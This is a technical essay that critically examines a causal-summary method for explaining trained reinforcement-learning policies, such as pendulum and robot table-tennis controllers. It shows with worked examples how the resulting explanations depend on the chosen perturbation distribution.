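The pendulum's returns cannot follow a bell curve exactly, because a bell curve has no limits and the returns do. The highest possible return is zero, and the worst possible reward is about −16.3 per step, so the return over the 125 counted steps cannot fall below about −2,034. This rules out an exact reduction in the strict sense, but not a loss of zero in the Gaussian version, which only needs the means, variances and covariance to match.

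The constant variance is harder to get around. Suppose that a position has a random error with mean 0 and variance 1, a push adds δ to it, and the cost is the square of the result. If the error follows a bell curve, the average cost is 1 + δ² and the variance of the cost is 2 + 4δ², so a push of size 1 triples the variance. The pendulum's reward also subtracts the squares of the angle and velocity, so disturbances that push the rod away from upright will generally make the return lower and more variable. A summary with zero loss almost certainly does not exist for this task. If it doesn't, neither uniqueness result applies, since both assume that one exists.

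Suppose we ignore these problems and consider only the torque shifts. Independent Gaussian draws have a positive density at every vector of 75 shifts, including a steady push, but this may make little practical difference in a data set of ordinary size.

If each shift has standard deviation s, a push of size s in the same direction at all 75 steps is a vector of length s√75, or about 8.7s. Random vectors have a standard deviation of only s along any fixed direction, so the steady push is about 8.7 standard deviations from the centre along its own direction. The table gives the same calculation for shorter pushes. Its last column is the expected number of vectors, out of 100,000, whose average shift over a given stretch of steps is at least s in a given direction.

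| Length of push (steps) | Distance from centre (standard deviations) | Expected number among 100,000 vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.2 | about 1,270 |
| 10 | 3.2 | about 78 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 0.4 |
| 40 | 6.3 | about 0.00001 |
| 75 | 8.7 | about 0.0000000000002 |

The data contain many pushes lasting five steps, some lasting ten, and almost none lasting twenty or more. Kekić and colleagues needed about 150 core-hours to collect the 100,000 vectors for one policy. At that rate, collecting a single vector with an average shift of s over all 75 steps would take an expected 600 trillion core-hours or more.

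The density at the steady push is about the same as at a typical random vector of 75 shifts, because both are about 8.7s long. Steady pushes are missing from the sample because 75 numbers can differ from one another in far more ways than they can stay close together. The formal condition of a positive density is therefore a poor guide to coverage, and a larger sample of independent shifts would hardly help. If steady pushes matter, the experimenter has to add them to the perturbation distribution deliberately.

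### What would justify a prediction for an unseen push

Other researchers have studied directly when data from some interventions can predict the effect of others. Saengkyongam, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Representations for Intervention Extrapolation*, consider an intervention A that affects an outcome Y only through an intermediate variable Z:

Z := MA + V
Y := ℓ(Z) + U

M is a matrix, ℓ can be any reasonably well-behaved curve, and V and U are noise that is independent of A. They prove that fitting Y directly to A is not enough, because two systems of this form can have the same average outcome for every intervention in the data but different outcomes for other interventions.

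Information about Z can fill the gap. Suppose Z = A + V, where V is noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the experimenter has only tried values of A between −1 and 1. To predict the outcome for A = 3, the experimenter needs to know what happens when Z is around 3. The data already include such cases, because Z exceeds 3 about 2% of the time when A = 1. The experimenter can estimate M by regressing Z on A, recover the noise as V = Z − MA, estimate the curve ℓ, and average ℓ(3M + V) over the noise. The prediction is valid even if ℓ is strongly curved.

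This is possible if the intervention acts linearly on Z and the noise can take Z to every possible value. Saengkyongam and colleagues show that if Z is hidden, recovering it up to an invertible linear transformation and a constant is enough. By this standard, the arbitrary scale of Z in a causal summary would do no harm. They contrast their result with earlier work on distribution generalisation, including Christiansen and colleagues (2021), which also uses outside variables to make predictions robust but does not allow nonlinear extrapolation.

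Part of the pendulum problem fits this scheme well. Apart from any later randomness in the policy, the return counted after step 75 depends only on the rod's angle and velocity when the disturbances end. Episodes start at every angle, so the data may well cover a wide range of these final states, and an experimenter could learn how the return depends on them. It is harder to predict which final state a steady push leads to. The effect of small pushes on the state is roughly linear close to upright, but not during a swing-up or when a push tips the rod over.

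The omega map of nTCR does not assume linearity, so it cannot extrapolate as a linear map would. Its Gaussian bumps fade outside the range of shifts in the data. Each bump is about 0.95 wide on the scale in the slides, so the map's contribution falls almost to zero a few units beyond the largest recorded shift, whatever the real effect is.

Predictions for new combinations of interventions need a different kind of assumption. Bravo-Hermsdorff, Watson and colleagues (2023), in *Intervention Generalization*, give an example with three interventions that can each be on or off. There are eight possible combinations, and the experimenter has tried six. Suppose that the probability of the system's state is proportional to a product of two positive factors, one that depends on interventions 1 and 2 and one that depends on interventions 2 and 3. Then the distribution with all three switched on follows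 from three experiments that do not include it:

p(1,1,1) ∝ p(1,1,0) · p(0,1,1) / p(0,1,0)

The structure justifies the prediction, and neither factor has to be linear or smooth. Bravo-Hermsdorff and colleagues warn that without such an analysis, a flexible model fitted only to data from one intervention at a time will still produce predictions for pairs, but these may reflect the model's default settings rather than the system.

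The pendulum has a very favourable structure in this respect. The shift at step t affects only the torque at step t, and the next state depends only on the current state and that torque. The probability of a whole episode is therefore a product with a separate factor for each shift:

p(episode | i) = p(s₀) Π_t p(a_t | s_t, i_t) p(s_t+1 | s_t, a_t)

Experiments with varied shifts could in principle determine every factor, and their product would give the effect of any combination, including a steady push. The data would still need enough visits to the states the new combination leads to. A deterministic simulator would also require learning the step-by-step equations, because the ratio formula fails when some probabilities are zero.

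In the toy system, this structure lets an experimenter learn from single pushes that the policy halves the error at each step, and then calculate the cost of any pair of pushes, which an additive omega map gets wrong. The recorded states and actions contain enough information to calculate this cost correctly, but the causal summary loses that information by combining all the shifts into a single number.

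## Why an approximate summary changes with the perturbations

When no summary matches the full system exactly, fitting one means accepting errors on some perturbations to reduce errors on others. Because the consistency loss gives common perturbations more weight, two experimenters who perturb the same policy in different ways can reach different explanations, even if both collect unlimited data.

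### When the weighting matters

Statisticians have studied this problem in regression, which fits an equation that predicts a response from one or more inputs. The fit chooses the parameters θ that minimise an average error:

E_x [ ℓ(θ; x) ]

Here ℓ(θ; x) is the expected error at input x, and the average is over the distribution of inputs. Buja, Berk and colleagues (2016), in *Models as Approximations II*, point out that if one θ gives the lowest error at every x, it also gives the lowest average error, however often each x occurs. If the best θ differs between inputs, the θ with the lowest average error is a compromise that depends on the distribution of inputs. They call a fitted quantity well-specified if it is the same for every input distribution with enough variation to determine it.

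This argument also applies to the consistency loss, which is an average of the same kind. The vector of shifts i takes the place of x, and the two maps and the other fitted numbers take the place of θ. An exact reduction is the best summary at every i, so the weighting made no difference in the ideal case of the previous section. The error doesn't have to be zero for this to hold, as long as one summary is best at every i. For example, if the data follow a straight line plus noise, every line makes errors at every input, but the same line is best at all of them.

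For a straight line fitted by least squares, the companion paper *Models as Approximations I* (2014) proves that the slopes depend on the distribution of inputs if and only if the average response is nonlinear. Two studies can therefore fit the same equation to the same variables and get different slopes, even with opposite signs, that each accurately describe their own data. Using data on homelessness in Los Angeles, Buja and colleagues gave extra weight to different groups of census tracts. The coefficient for the share of minority residents was negative when the extra weight went to tracts where that share was low, and positive when it went to tracts where the share was high.

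Kekić and colleagues choose shifts just large enough to lower the average return. If the return responded linearly to shifts centred on zero, gains and losses would cancel and the average would stay the same, however large the shifts. The lower average therefore shows that the response is curved at the chosen size, so a linear summary will be misspecified.

The noise level of a summary can also depend on the distribution of pushes. In an earlier example, a push of size δ gave a cost with variance 2 + 4δ². A summary has only one noise variance for all pushes, so the fitted value is the average, which is 3 when the pushes have a standard deviation of 0.5 and 6 when it is 1. A reader who used this number to measure how erratic the policy is would partly be measuring the spread of the experimenter's pushes.

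### A straight line through a curve

The effect is easy to calculate when there is only one shift. The following example, which is not a published result, uses squared error in place of the consistency loss. Squared error penalizes wrong average predictions but, unlike the consistency loss, does not penalize wrong spreads.

Suppose that shifting an action by d changes the average return by d − d³. Small positive shifts help, with the largest benefit near 0.58, and shifts above 1 do harm. Negative shifts have the opposite effects. The summary is a straight line with slope β. For any symmetric distribution of shifts centred on zero, the slope with the lowest average squared error is

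β = E[d(d − d³)] / E[d²] = 1 − E[d⁴] / E[d²]

The table gives this slope for three distributions with variance v, and then for a standard deviation of 0.7.

| Distribution of shifts | Slope | Slope at standard deviation 0.7 | Variation in return explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1 − 3v | −0.47 | 13% |
| Uniform | 1 − 1.8v | 0.12 | 9% |
| Two points, equally likely | 1 − v | 0.51 | 100% |

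All three distributions have the same mean and standard deviation, but an engineer who used the slope to adjust the action would lower it after the Gaussian experiment and raise it after the two-point experiment. The difference comes from large shifts. About 15% of the Gaussian shifts are larger than 1 in either direction, but they account for about 84% of E[d⁴], so they largely determine the slope. The two-point shifts are never larger than 0.7 in either direction, and a positive shift of that size still helps.

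A close fit does not show that a summary will hold for other perturbations. The two-point summary fits its own data perfectly, because a line can be drawn through any two points. For a shift of 1.5, it predicts a gain of 0.77, but the return falls by 1.88.

With much weaker shifts, the three slopes are nearly equal. At a standard deviation of 0.1 they are 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99. *Models as Approximations I* explains that a wrong model looks well-specified over a narrow range of inputs because nearly any smooth curve is almost straight over a short distance. Summaries that match when fitted to several kinds of weak perturbation may still differ for strong ones.

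Curvature also makes the fitted slope vary from one sample to the next, even without noise. *Models as Approximations I* illustrates this with two sets of five points from the same noise-free curve, which produce different fitted lines. In the example above, a fit to 100 Gaussian shifts would typically miss the slope of −0.47 by about 0.3, and a fit to 100,000 would miss it by about 0.01. Two small experiments on a deterministic simulator could therefore give conflicting explanations just because they drew different shifts.

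A nonlinear map solves most of these problems. A flexible curve fitted to either the Gaussian or the uniform shifts will recover d − d³, so the weighting stops mattering wherever there are enough data. This is an advantage of nTCR over the linear method, but it holds only over the range the shifts cover. The two-point data fix the curve at two values and leave the rest to the fitting procedure. The uniform data contain no shifts beyond 1.21, and fewer than 0.3% of the Gaussian shifts lie beyond 2.1.

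### The same problem in control engineering

Control engineers often replace a nonlinear machine with a linear model because linear models are much easier to analyse. Their standard tool is the best linear approximation, which is the linear model with the smallest mean squared error for a given class of random inputs. *Using the Best Linear Approximation With Varying Excitation Signals for Nonlinear System Characterization* (Fakhrizadeh Esfahani, Schoukens and Vanbeylen, 2016) states that this approximation depends on the class of inputs.

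The simplest case is a static nonlinearity, whose output depends only on the current input. According to a result called Bussgang's theorem, its best linear approximation for Gaussian inputs is a single constant. Fakhrizadeh Esfahani and colleagues extend the proof to inputs whose mean is not zero and note that the constant depends on both the mean and the variance. For the curve d − d³ it is

k = 1 − 3(m² + v)

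where m is the mean. Weak jitter with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives a slope of 0.97 around zero, but −0.5 around a steady offset of 0.7. An experiment with shifts centred on zero would miss this reversal if the shifts were weak.

If the system has memory, the correlation of the inputs over time also matters. Take the toy system from the background section, with a policy that halves the error at each step. Suppose the return depends on the position s through s − s³ and the pushes are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.4. The slope of the return against position is then 0.36 for independent pushes, about −0.92 for pushes that hardly change from one step to the next, and about 0.79 for pushes that nearly alternate in sign. The policy and the typical size of a push are the same in all three cases.

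Correlated shifts can also cause a fit to assign weight to an action that has no effect. *Linear approximations of nonlinear FIR systems for separable input processes* (2005) studies systems whose output depends only on a limited number of recent inputs. The best linear approximation is an adequate model of this kind only if the input has a property called separability, which Gaussian signals have but many others do not.

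A linear fit can assign an effect to a shift that has none, even when the shifts are properly randomised. Suppose the return is d₁³, so an earlier shift d₀ has no effect. The experimenter generates the shifts from coin flips worth +1 or −1, and each shift is the current flip plus half the previous one. The best linear fit gives d₁ a coefficient of 1.82 and d₀ a coefficient of 0.57, so the experimenter would wrongly conclude that d₀ matters. This happens because the two shifts share a coin flip, so d₀ helps account for the curvature that a straight line in d₁ misses. Gaussian shifts with the same variance and correlation give d₀ a coefficient of exactly zero, and so do independent shifts of any shape. The shifts in the pendulum experiment are both Gaussian and independent, and either property is enough to prevent this error.

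Engineers have also used the dependence on inputs to study a system's structure. *Structure discrimination in block-oriented models using linear approximations* (Schoukens, Pintelon and colleagues, 2015) shows that linear approximations around several operating points can reveal how a nonlinear system is built. The method tracks the poles and zeros of each approximation. The poles determine how quickly the response to a push dies out. In the toy system, where the policy removes a fraction k of the error at each step, the pole is 1 − k. If a motor limit weakened the correction for large errors, stronger pushes would produce an approximation with a smaller k, and the pole would move towards 1.

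Fakhrizadeh Esfahani and colleagues find that poles that move with the size or mean of the input are a sign of nonlinear feedback. In a simple chain with one nonlinear element between two linear ones, the poles and zeros stay fixed and only the overall gain changes. They caution that other structures can produce the same patterns. Still, because a policy and its environment form a feedback loop, how a summary changes with the perturbations may reveal more about the policy than any one summary does.

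### Two shifts and an additive map

Flexible curves do not cure the other limitation described earlier, that an additive map has no term for pairs of shifts. For a second illustration, suppose the return is d₀d₁, the product of two successive shifts. It rises when both push the same way and falls when they push in opposite directions. The shifts are jointly Gaussian, each with variance 1, and their correlation is r. The summary is additive, like the maps of nTCR:

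f₀(d₀) + f₁(d₁) + c

The two functions can have any shape. To find the best f₀, take the average return for a given d₀, which is r·d₀², and subtract what f₁ already accounts for. The solution turns out to be a parabola for each shift, with the same coefficient b:

b = r − b·r², so b = r / (1 + r²)

For independent shifts, b is zero; it is about 0.50 at r = 0.9 and about −0.50 at r = −0.9. A heat map of the summary would show strong shifts in either direction raising the return at r = 0.9 and lowering it at r = −0.9, and it would be blank for independent shifts. None of the three maps would show the actual rule, which is that whether a strong shift helps or hurts depends on the direction of the other shift.

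The score would not reveal the problem here either. The additive summary explains 4r²/(1 + r²)² of the variation in return, which is about 99% at both r = 0.9 and r = −0.9, so each of the two opposite explanations would fit its own data almost perfectly. If somebody used the explanation from r = 0.9 to predict returns at r = −0.9, the mean squared error would be almost six times that of always guessing the average return.

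An experimenter who checked the shifts one step at a time would see no difference between these experiments, because each shift follows the same bell curve in all of them. *Models as Approximations I* warns that when there are many inputs, such differences are almost impossible to diagnose from summaries of one variable at a time. *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) notes that the effects shown in its single-input pictures are larger with several inputs. Both points apply to the pendulum experiment, which has 75 shifts.

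Adding a term for the product d₀d₁ would fix the example, since its coefficient is 1 whatever the correlation. The pendulum has 75 shifts, which form 2,775 pairs. With 128 bumps per shift, an additive omega map has 9,600 weights. Giving every pair a full grid of bumps would add about 45 million more, all fitted to 100,000 shift vectors. The resulting map would be much harder to read and would still miss effects that involve three or more shifts. A sparser set of interactions might be manageable, but the experimenter would need a way to choose them.

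### One high-level change, many low-level ones

According to Kekić and colleagues, their summary means that the return "is changed by acting on the high-level cause". An experimenter can act on that cause, Z, only by pushing the motor, and many different sequences of pushes change Z by the same amount.

The philosophers Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines discussed this problem in 2004 under the name "ambiguous manipulations". The usual example is total cholesterol, which is the sum of several components, including LDL and HDL. In a simplified version, each unit of LDL raises the risk of heart disease by one point and each unit of HDL lowers it by one point. A diet that adds eight units of LDL and two of HDL then raises the risk by six points, while a drug that adds two of LDL and eight of HDL lowers it by six. Both raise total cholesterol by ten units, so a ten-unit increase has no definite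 effect on risk unless the way it is produced is specified.

The two-shift example has the same ambiguity. Under the summary fitted at r = 0.9, the pairs (1, 1) and (1, −1) move Z by the same amount, but the first gives a return of 1 and the second −1. The summary is accurate on average because about 86% of the pairs in its data push in the same direction. It describes the effect of raising Z in the way most common in those data.

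Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, use the example of setting a room to 70°F. This is ambiguous in principle, since superheating one corner and freezing the rest could produce the same average. Nobody worries about this because a heater's fan mixes the air, so people know roughly what they will get. Beckers et al. propose representing this knowledge as an intervention distribution, the probability of each low-level change given the high-level one.

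Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2024), in *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions*, build the same idea into their definition of an intervention on a summary variable T:

p(y | do(T = t)) = Σ_x p*(x | t) · p(y | do(X = x))

The notation do(X = x) means setting the low-level variables X to the values x. The weights p*(x | t) depend on how T summarises X and on a prior over low-level interventions, which the user has to choose. Simoes and colleagues choose a uniform prior. The formula shows this dependence explicitly, but a heat map does not.

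For a thermostat, the intervention distribution comes from physics and engineering, since the fan mixes the air whether or not anyone is running an experiment. For the pendulum, it comes from the experimenter's random number generator, so disturbances after the experiment may not move Z in the same mixture of ways.

### Judging a summary by its worst case

One response is to use the measure from Beckers and colleagues mentioned earlier, which takes the largest mismatch over all allowed interventions and averages only over background conditions.

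They don't think this is always the right standard. Often "the whole point of an abstraction" is to exclude rare boundary cases, as when physicists apply the ideal gas law only to gases in equilibrium. Their second measure averages the error over the low-level ways of making each high-level change, then takes the largest result across high-level changes. The consistency loss averages over the high-level changes too. If the shifts in an experiment seldom moved Z far, a large error about big changes in Z would count in full under their second measure but would hardly affect the consistency loss.

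The single-shift example shows what the worst case does and doesn't remove. If the experimenter allows every shift between −R and R, the straight line with the smallest maximum error has a slope of

β = 1 − 0.75R²

With a worst-case measure, the slope depends on R, the largest shift allowed, but not on the shape of the distribution. Experimenters using Gaussian and uniform shifts will therefore get the same slope if they use the same R. Changing R changes the slope, which is 0.25 for R = 1 and about −0.69 for R = 1.5. Gaussian shifts have no largest possible value, so experimenters who use them have to impose a cutoff. A boundary is easier to state and defend than a whole distribution, but experimenters still have to choose it.

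*Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions* (Zennaro, Drávucz and colleagues, 2023) shows that a method can learn summaries by minimising a worst-case error, which the user can restrict to relevant interventions. The method relates two causal models of the same system whose variables take a limited number of values, and the paper applies it to data on battery manufacturing from laboratories in France and the UK. A worst-case version for trained policies would need some shortcut, because nobody could search every sequence of 75 continuous shifts in the same way.

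More recent work uses distributions instead of single interventions. In *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2026) look for a summary that performs well even when the system's background noise, which they call the environment, follows the worst distribution within some distance of the recorded one. However, they average over interventions using a fixed distribution q "for computational practicality".

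For a pendulum, this kind of robustness would help if the starting angles or the sensor noise changed, but not if somebody replaced brief random shifts with steady ones, because q would still contain only the brief shifts. Felekis and colleagues also report robustness to errors in the map from low-level to high-level interventions, but a wrong map is a different problem from an unrepresentative q.

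Their approach might be adapted by treating the action shifts as part of the environment and guarding against nearby distributions of shifts, since a random shift in a model with additive noise has the same effect as extra noise. A rough calculation suggests that this would be imprecise. By the distance they use (2-Wasserstein), independent shifts at 75 steps are about 11.5 standard deviations away from a steady push of the same typical size, drawn once per episode. Independent shifts 2.3 times as strong are equally far from the original shifts. A summary that had to hold under steady pushes would therefore also have to hold under much stronger jitter, and it might be too conservative to be informative about either.

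### Is an average effect still a causal fact?

A defender of the method can reply that a summary can depend on the perturbations and still be true. The experimenter drew the shifts at random, so the measured changes in return are effects of the shifts, and their average under a stated distribution is as real as any other causal quantity. Medical trials also report average effects for the patients they enrolled, and few people call those results artefacts. Kekić and colleagues describe their summaries as "etiological" explanations, which identify the origins of variation in the return, and that variation depends on what the experimenter varied.

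Other measures of causation also require a distribution over interventions. Comolatti and Hoel (2022), in *Causal Emergence Is Widespread Across Measures of Causation*, compare more than a dozen measures of how strongly a cause produces an effect. Many of them use the probability that the effect would have occurred without the cause, which depends on what would have happened instead. Critics have objected to the common choice of spreading the interventions as evenly as possible, but any other choice would also need a justification.

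Even a line fitted to a curve has a precise causal meaning. *Interpretation of Linear Regression Coefficients under Mean Model Miss-Specification* (2014) interprets the slope as describing how the average response changes when the distribution of the input changes. In the two-point experiment, the slope of 0.51 correctly implies that raising the frequency of the +0.7 shift from 50% to 55% would raise the average return by about 0.036. For Gaussian shifts, making high values slightly more common amounts to moving the bell curve slightly to the right. The slope of −0.47 is therefore the per-unit effect of adding a small constant offset while the random shifts continue.

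The reply is correct, but it supports a narrower claim than most readers will take from a heat map. An engineer who adds a small offset to a motor that doesn't jitter would see a slope close to +1 instead of −0.47. Stating the distribution isn't always enough either. If the two-point jitter continued, a small constant offset would lower the return by 0.47 per unit, even though the fitted slope is +0.51. The slope describes a change in how often each of the two shifts occurs, but an offset creates shifts that were never in the data.

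The comparison with medical trials is also limited. Trials usually enrol people who have the disease, and doctors can ask whether their own patients resemble those participants, whereas Gaussian shifts chosen by default are not a sample of any real disturbances.

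## What the method found in simulated systems and trained policies

The theory leaves open whether the fitting procedure finds the correct summary when there is one, and whether it produces anything trustworthy for a trained policy, which almost certainly has no exact summary. Experiments can answer both questions. For the first, researchers can build systems whose correct summary can be calculated from a formula. A trained policy has no such formula, so support for its summary has to come from other evidence about how the policy behaves.

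### Ten random systems with a known answer

Kekić and colleagues generated ten random causal models, each with nine variables and one target. The nine variables influence one another through small random neural networks, and each has Gaussian noise with variance 1. The researchers shifted all nine by independent Gaussian draws, also with variance 1. For each model, they drew 10 million vectors of shifts and took 1,024 samples with each, about 10 billion in all. The tau and omega maps were neural networks with roughly 12 million parameters in total, and each fit took about 48 hours on a GPU.

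The consistency loss fell to nearly zero, and the learned maps converged to the correct ones. Kekić and colleagues measured the agreement by comparing the learned and correct values of Z across many samples, after rescaling them because Z's scale is arbitrary. Apart from a factor that depends only on the number of samples, their error measure equals √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the two values. The measure is sensitive to small disagreements, since even a correlation of 0.99 gives an error of 0.14.

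The test also had much better coverage than the pendulum experiment. About 13,500 of its 10 million vectors push the nine variables in the same given direction by an average of at least one standard deviation, while the pendulum data contain essentially no comparable vectors.

### A target that responds in a straight line

The ten models belong to a family for which Kekić and colleagues prove that an exact summary exists. With a single target, the equations are

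X := f(X) + U + i
Y := b · (X − f(X)) + U₀

where b is a list of nine random weights. The first equation implies that X − f(X) = U + i. Substituting this into the second gives

Y = b · (U + i) + U₀

The nonlinear function f has dropped out. A vector of shifts moves the average target by b · i and leaves its variance unchanged, which is just what the two-variable summary requires. The exact maps are

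τ(X) = b · (X − f(X))
ω(i) = b · i

so the tau map can be strongly curved while the omega map is a plain weighted sum.

These systems are unusual because the knock-on effects of changing a variable never reach the target. For example, if X₂ equals X₁² plus noise, changing X₁ also changes X₂. But the target depends on X₂ − X₁², which subtracts exactly what X₁ contributed. For a policy, knock-on effects are most of what matters. The pendulum's reward depends on the whole angle, including the part that earlier states predict.

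The test shows that nTCR can recover a nonlinear tau map when data are plentiful, which linear TCR could not do. It can't show whether explanations depend on the choice of perturbations, because the response in these models is linear, so the correct explanation is the same whether the shifts are Gaussian or uniform, brief or lasting.

### Weaker shifts, worse recovery

Kekić and colleagues varied the size of the shifts in a smaller experiment on three-variable models. They kept the noise fixed, set the variance of the shifts to 0.1, 1 or 10, and fitted each data set with and without the penalty that pulls Z towards a bell curve. They averaged the results over ten random models.

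The method recovered the known maps less and less accurately as the shifts weakened. The penalty made little difference at variances of 1 and 10 but helped substantially at 0.1, where the unpenalised fit had produced the artificial peaks described earlier. Kekić and colleagues conclude that shifts must be strong enough, relative to the noise, to change the target detectably.

The correct answer was the same at all three sizes, so the differences must come from limited data and the fitting procedure, not from the kind of approximation error described in the previous section. If an experimenter gets different heat maps from weak and strong shifts, the policy may respond differently to small and large disturbances, or the weak shifts may have been too faint to learn from. Repeating the weak experiment with many more episodes would help distinguish these explanations, because only the second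 problem shrinks with more data.

Size was the only property of the shifts that changed. All three distributions were independent Gaussian draws centred on zero.

### Chains, wells and springs

Kekić, Schölkopf and Besserve tested the linear method in a similar way in *Targeted Reduction of Causal Models*. They generated 20 linear models with random connection strengths between −1 and 1, fitted a summary with one cause to each, and compared its weights with the formula using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of weights are proportional. The learned weights converged to the correct ones. These models also have a correct answer that holds for every distribution of shifts.

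A second test used ten variables, nine of them in two separate chains that both lead to the target. The researchers asked for a summary with two causes, and the method assigned one to each chain. Within each chain, the weights followed the same pattern as in the simpler chain described earlier. This separation came partly from two penalties added to the consistency loss, one for causes that share variables and another for leaving one cause with nearly all the weight. Without such penalties, a single cause could cover both chains.

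The test on four masses joined by springs used the same penalties. The target was the speed of the centre of mass along a diagonal, and the method correctly identified horizontal and vertical motion as two independent causes. The learned equation was roughly −0.226Z₁ + 0.220Z₂. The minus sign has no physical meaning, since the direction in which each Z increases is arbitrary. The method identified these causes without being given any equations of motion, but the springs' internal forces cancel whatever the pushes are, so another distribution of pushes should have led to the same summary.

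A ball in a double well is more like a policy. The ball starts in the left of two valleys, loses energy to friction, and comes to rest in one of them. At each time step, the researchers added a small random amount to its velocity. The target was positive for the right valley and negative for the left. No linear summary can be exact, because the outcome depends on whether the ball clears the hump between the valleys.

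The linear summary still gives a sensible account. Its weights are largest around the time the ball crosses the hump or fails to, and greater velocity to the right raises the predicted target. The ball's position near the end of the run would predict the outcome better, but the summary gives it little weight. *Targeted Reduction of Causal Models* treats this as an advantage because a push at the end comes too late to change much.

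That conclusion depends on the size of the pushes. The friction is strong enough and the pushes small enough that a ball crosses the hump at most once and then stays. Much harder pushes could knock a settled ball back over the hump late in the run, and late velocities would then matter too. The paper's account of the decisive moment is correct for the pushes it used, but that moment depends on the pushes as well as on the valleys and the friction.

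### Policy A: a better side to start from

Kekić and colleagues next applied nTCR to two pendulum policies, A and B. They trained the policies with PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, on its default settings. Training for 1 million steps took 50 minutes on an ordinary processor. For each policy, they then collected the ten million perturbed episodes described earlier. Fitting the summary took about two hours on a graphics processor.

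For Policy A, the tau maps separate two groups of episodes. Episodes in which the rod starts at the bottom right and swings clockwise tend to have higher returns than those in which it starts at the bottom left and swings counterclockwise. This asymmetry must come from the policy, because the simulated physics is the same in both directions and starting angles are equally likely on either side.

To check this, Kekić and colleagues compared average returns by starting side. In their slides, the average return is −28.01 for rods that start on the right and −30.38 for rods that start on the left, each with a standard error of 0.04. The gap is about 8% of the average return and more than 40 times its standard error, so it isn't due to chance.

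This check needs neither the causal summary nor the torque shifts. The simulator already draws the starting angle at random, so sorting ordinary episodes by starting side amounts to a randomised experiment on the starting side. The heat map helped the researchers decide where to look, but plotting the return against the starting angle would have shown the same gap.

The returns support a slightly different claim from the heat map. The heat map highlights rods near the bottom, but both groups in the returns comparison start between 45° and 135° from upright, so half of each starting range is above the horizontal. Also, a rod released on the right normally falls clockwise, so the comparison doesn't separate the starting side from the direction of the swing. The policy may be worse at swinging counterclockwise, or it may handle particular positions on the left badly whichever way the rod is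 moving. Starting rods at the bottom with equal speeds in both directions would distinguish these possibilities.

Another plot shows the ten test episodes with the highest predicted returns and the ten with the lowest. These episodes follow the two patterns in the heat map. Since they were chosen using nTCR's own predictions, the plot confirms that the researchers read the map correctly, but not that the predictions were right.

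### Policy B: falling over to one side

Policy B has a more obvious fault, which is that it does not reliably keep the rod upright. The rod tips over in the positive direction, and the policy then applies positive torque to swing it through a full turn back to the top. Policy B probably also gets a much lower average return than Policy A. The constant term in its linear summary is −115.0, compared with −28.5 for Policy A, although this constant equals the average return only if Z averages zero.

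The omega map indicates that shifting the torque towards negative values would raise the return, particularly late in the disturbed stretch. Kekić and colleagues infer that more negative torque near the top would stop the rod from tipping over.

They checked this by plotting the rod's average x-position over the 200 steps, which shows that the policy fails to hold the rod steady. They define x and y as the cosine and sine of the angle. If the plot uses this definition, it shows how far the rod is from upright but not which way it falls, because the cosine is the same on both sides. The direction would then have to come from the individual episodes, which they also supplied as videos.

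Either way, the check shows the fault but not that a negative push would correct it, though it is reasonable to expect one to help a rod that keeps falling in the positive direction. The random shifts are better evidence because the experimenter assigned them independently of everything else in the episode. If the omega map fits the data well, vectors with more negative late shifts did lead to higher returns on average. But this supports only the average effect of brief, zero-centred shifts. Nobody reported the return from running the policy with a deliberate negative correction near the top.

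Such a correction would also depend on the state, unlike any perturbation in the data. The map's recommendation is an average over rods that were upright, falling or halfway through a full turn, while the correction would apply only to rods near the top.

### Two summaries of the same episodes

Kekić and colleagues also fitted linear TCR to the data from both policies. This changes the kind of summary but keeps the same perturbations, so the comparison shows how much of an explanation comes from the choice of maps.

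For Policy B, the two methods give the same main recommendation. Both omega maps favour more negative torque. The linear tau map is also strongly negative for torque at the start of the episode and fairly neutral in the second half. A linear summary can detect the fault because it is one-sided.

For Policy A the methods disagree. The linear tau weights for angle and torque are unstable and show no clear pattern in the first half of the disturbed stretch, and are mostly negative in the second half. The weights for angular velocity are close to zero except for a peak at the last step, which the researchers could not explain. An engineer who had only these weights would probably not have noticed that the policy does better from one side.

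Kekić and colleagues take the negative weights to mean that large angles and large corrective torques late in an episode go with low returns, and say that the linear model misses the asymmetry entirely. But a linear weight cannot represent distance from upright, so a negative weight on the angle means that positive angles go with lower returns than negative ones. Positive angles are on the left, and rods that start there do worse, so the linear map may contain a faint trace of the asymmetry.

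The returns by starting side independently support the nonlinear account of Policy A, so the nonlinear summary was better here. The agreement on Policy B is harder to interpret. It reduces the likelihood that the recommendation is an artefact of the Gaussian bumps, but both methods learned from the same 100,000 vectors. If brief random shifts misrepresent what a lasting correction would do, both methods' results will be misleading.

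### Robot table tennis

The second task is much harder to simulate. A simulated robot arm, based on a real one, has four joints and eight air-driven artificial muscles. It has to return balls from a ball gun to the middle of the opponent's side of the table. At each step the policy observes the positions and velocities of the ball and joints, as well as the muscle pressures, and chooses changes to the desired pressure in each muscle.

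The policy receives a reward only at the end. If the racket touches the ball, the reward is

max(1 − (d/3)^0.75, −0.2)

where d is the distance between the landing point and the target. If the racket misses, the reward is minus the closest distance between ball and racket. Training lasted 3 million steps and took about 10 hours. Kekić and colleagues then collected as many perturbed episodes as for each pendulum policy.

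In the tau map for the joint that produces most of the swing, returns are higher when the arm swings back before the ball arrives and forward as it arrives, and lower when the arm swings forward too early. For two other joints, contributions around the time of contact are highest at angles near 45°, which hold the racket fairly high and far out, and lowest at larger angles, which bring it lower and closer to the base.

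The other findings are that balls are harder to return when they travel towards the outside edge of the table or bounce closer to the net. The researchers checked this by plotting where 400 missed balls passed relative to the racket. More passed above the racket than below it, and more on the outer side than on the inner side.

This pattern fits the maps, but the comparison is indirect because the pattern shows where the racket was relative to the balls it missed, while the finding is about which balls are hard to hit. A plot of misses alone also cannot give a miss rate. If the ball gun sent more balls to the outside, that side would have more misses even if every ball were equally difficult. A direct test would sort all episodes by bounce point and calculate the share of misses in each group. Like the test of Policy A's starting side, it would need no perturbations.

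#### Padding and small effects

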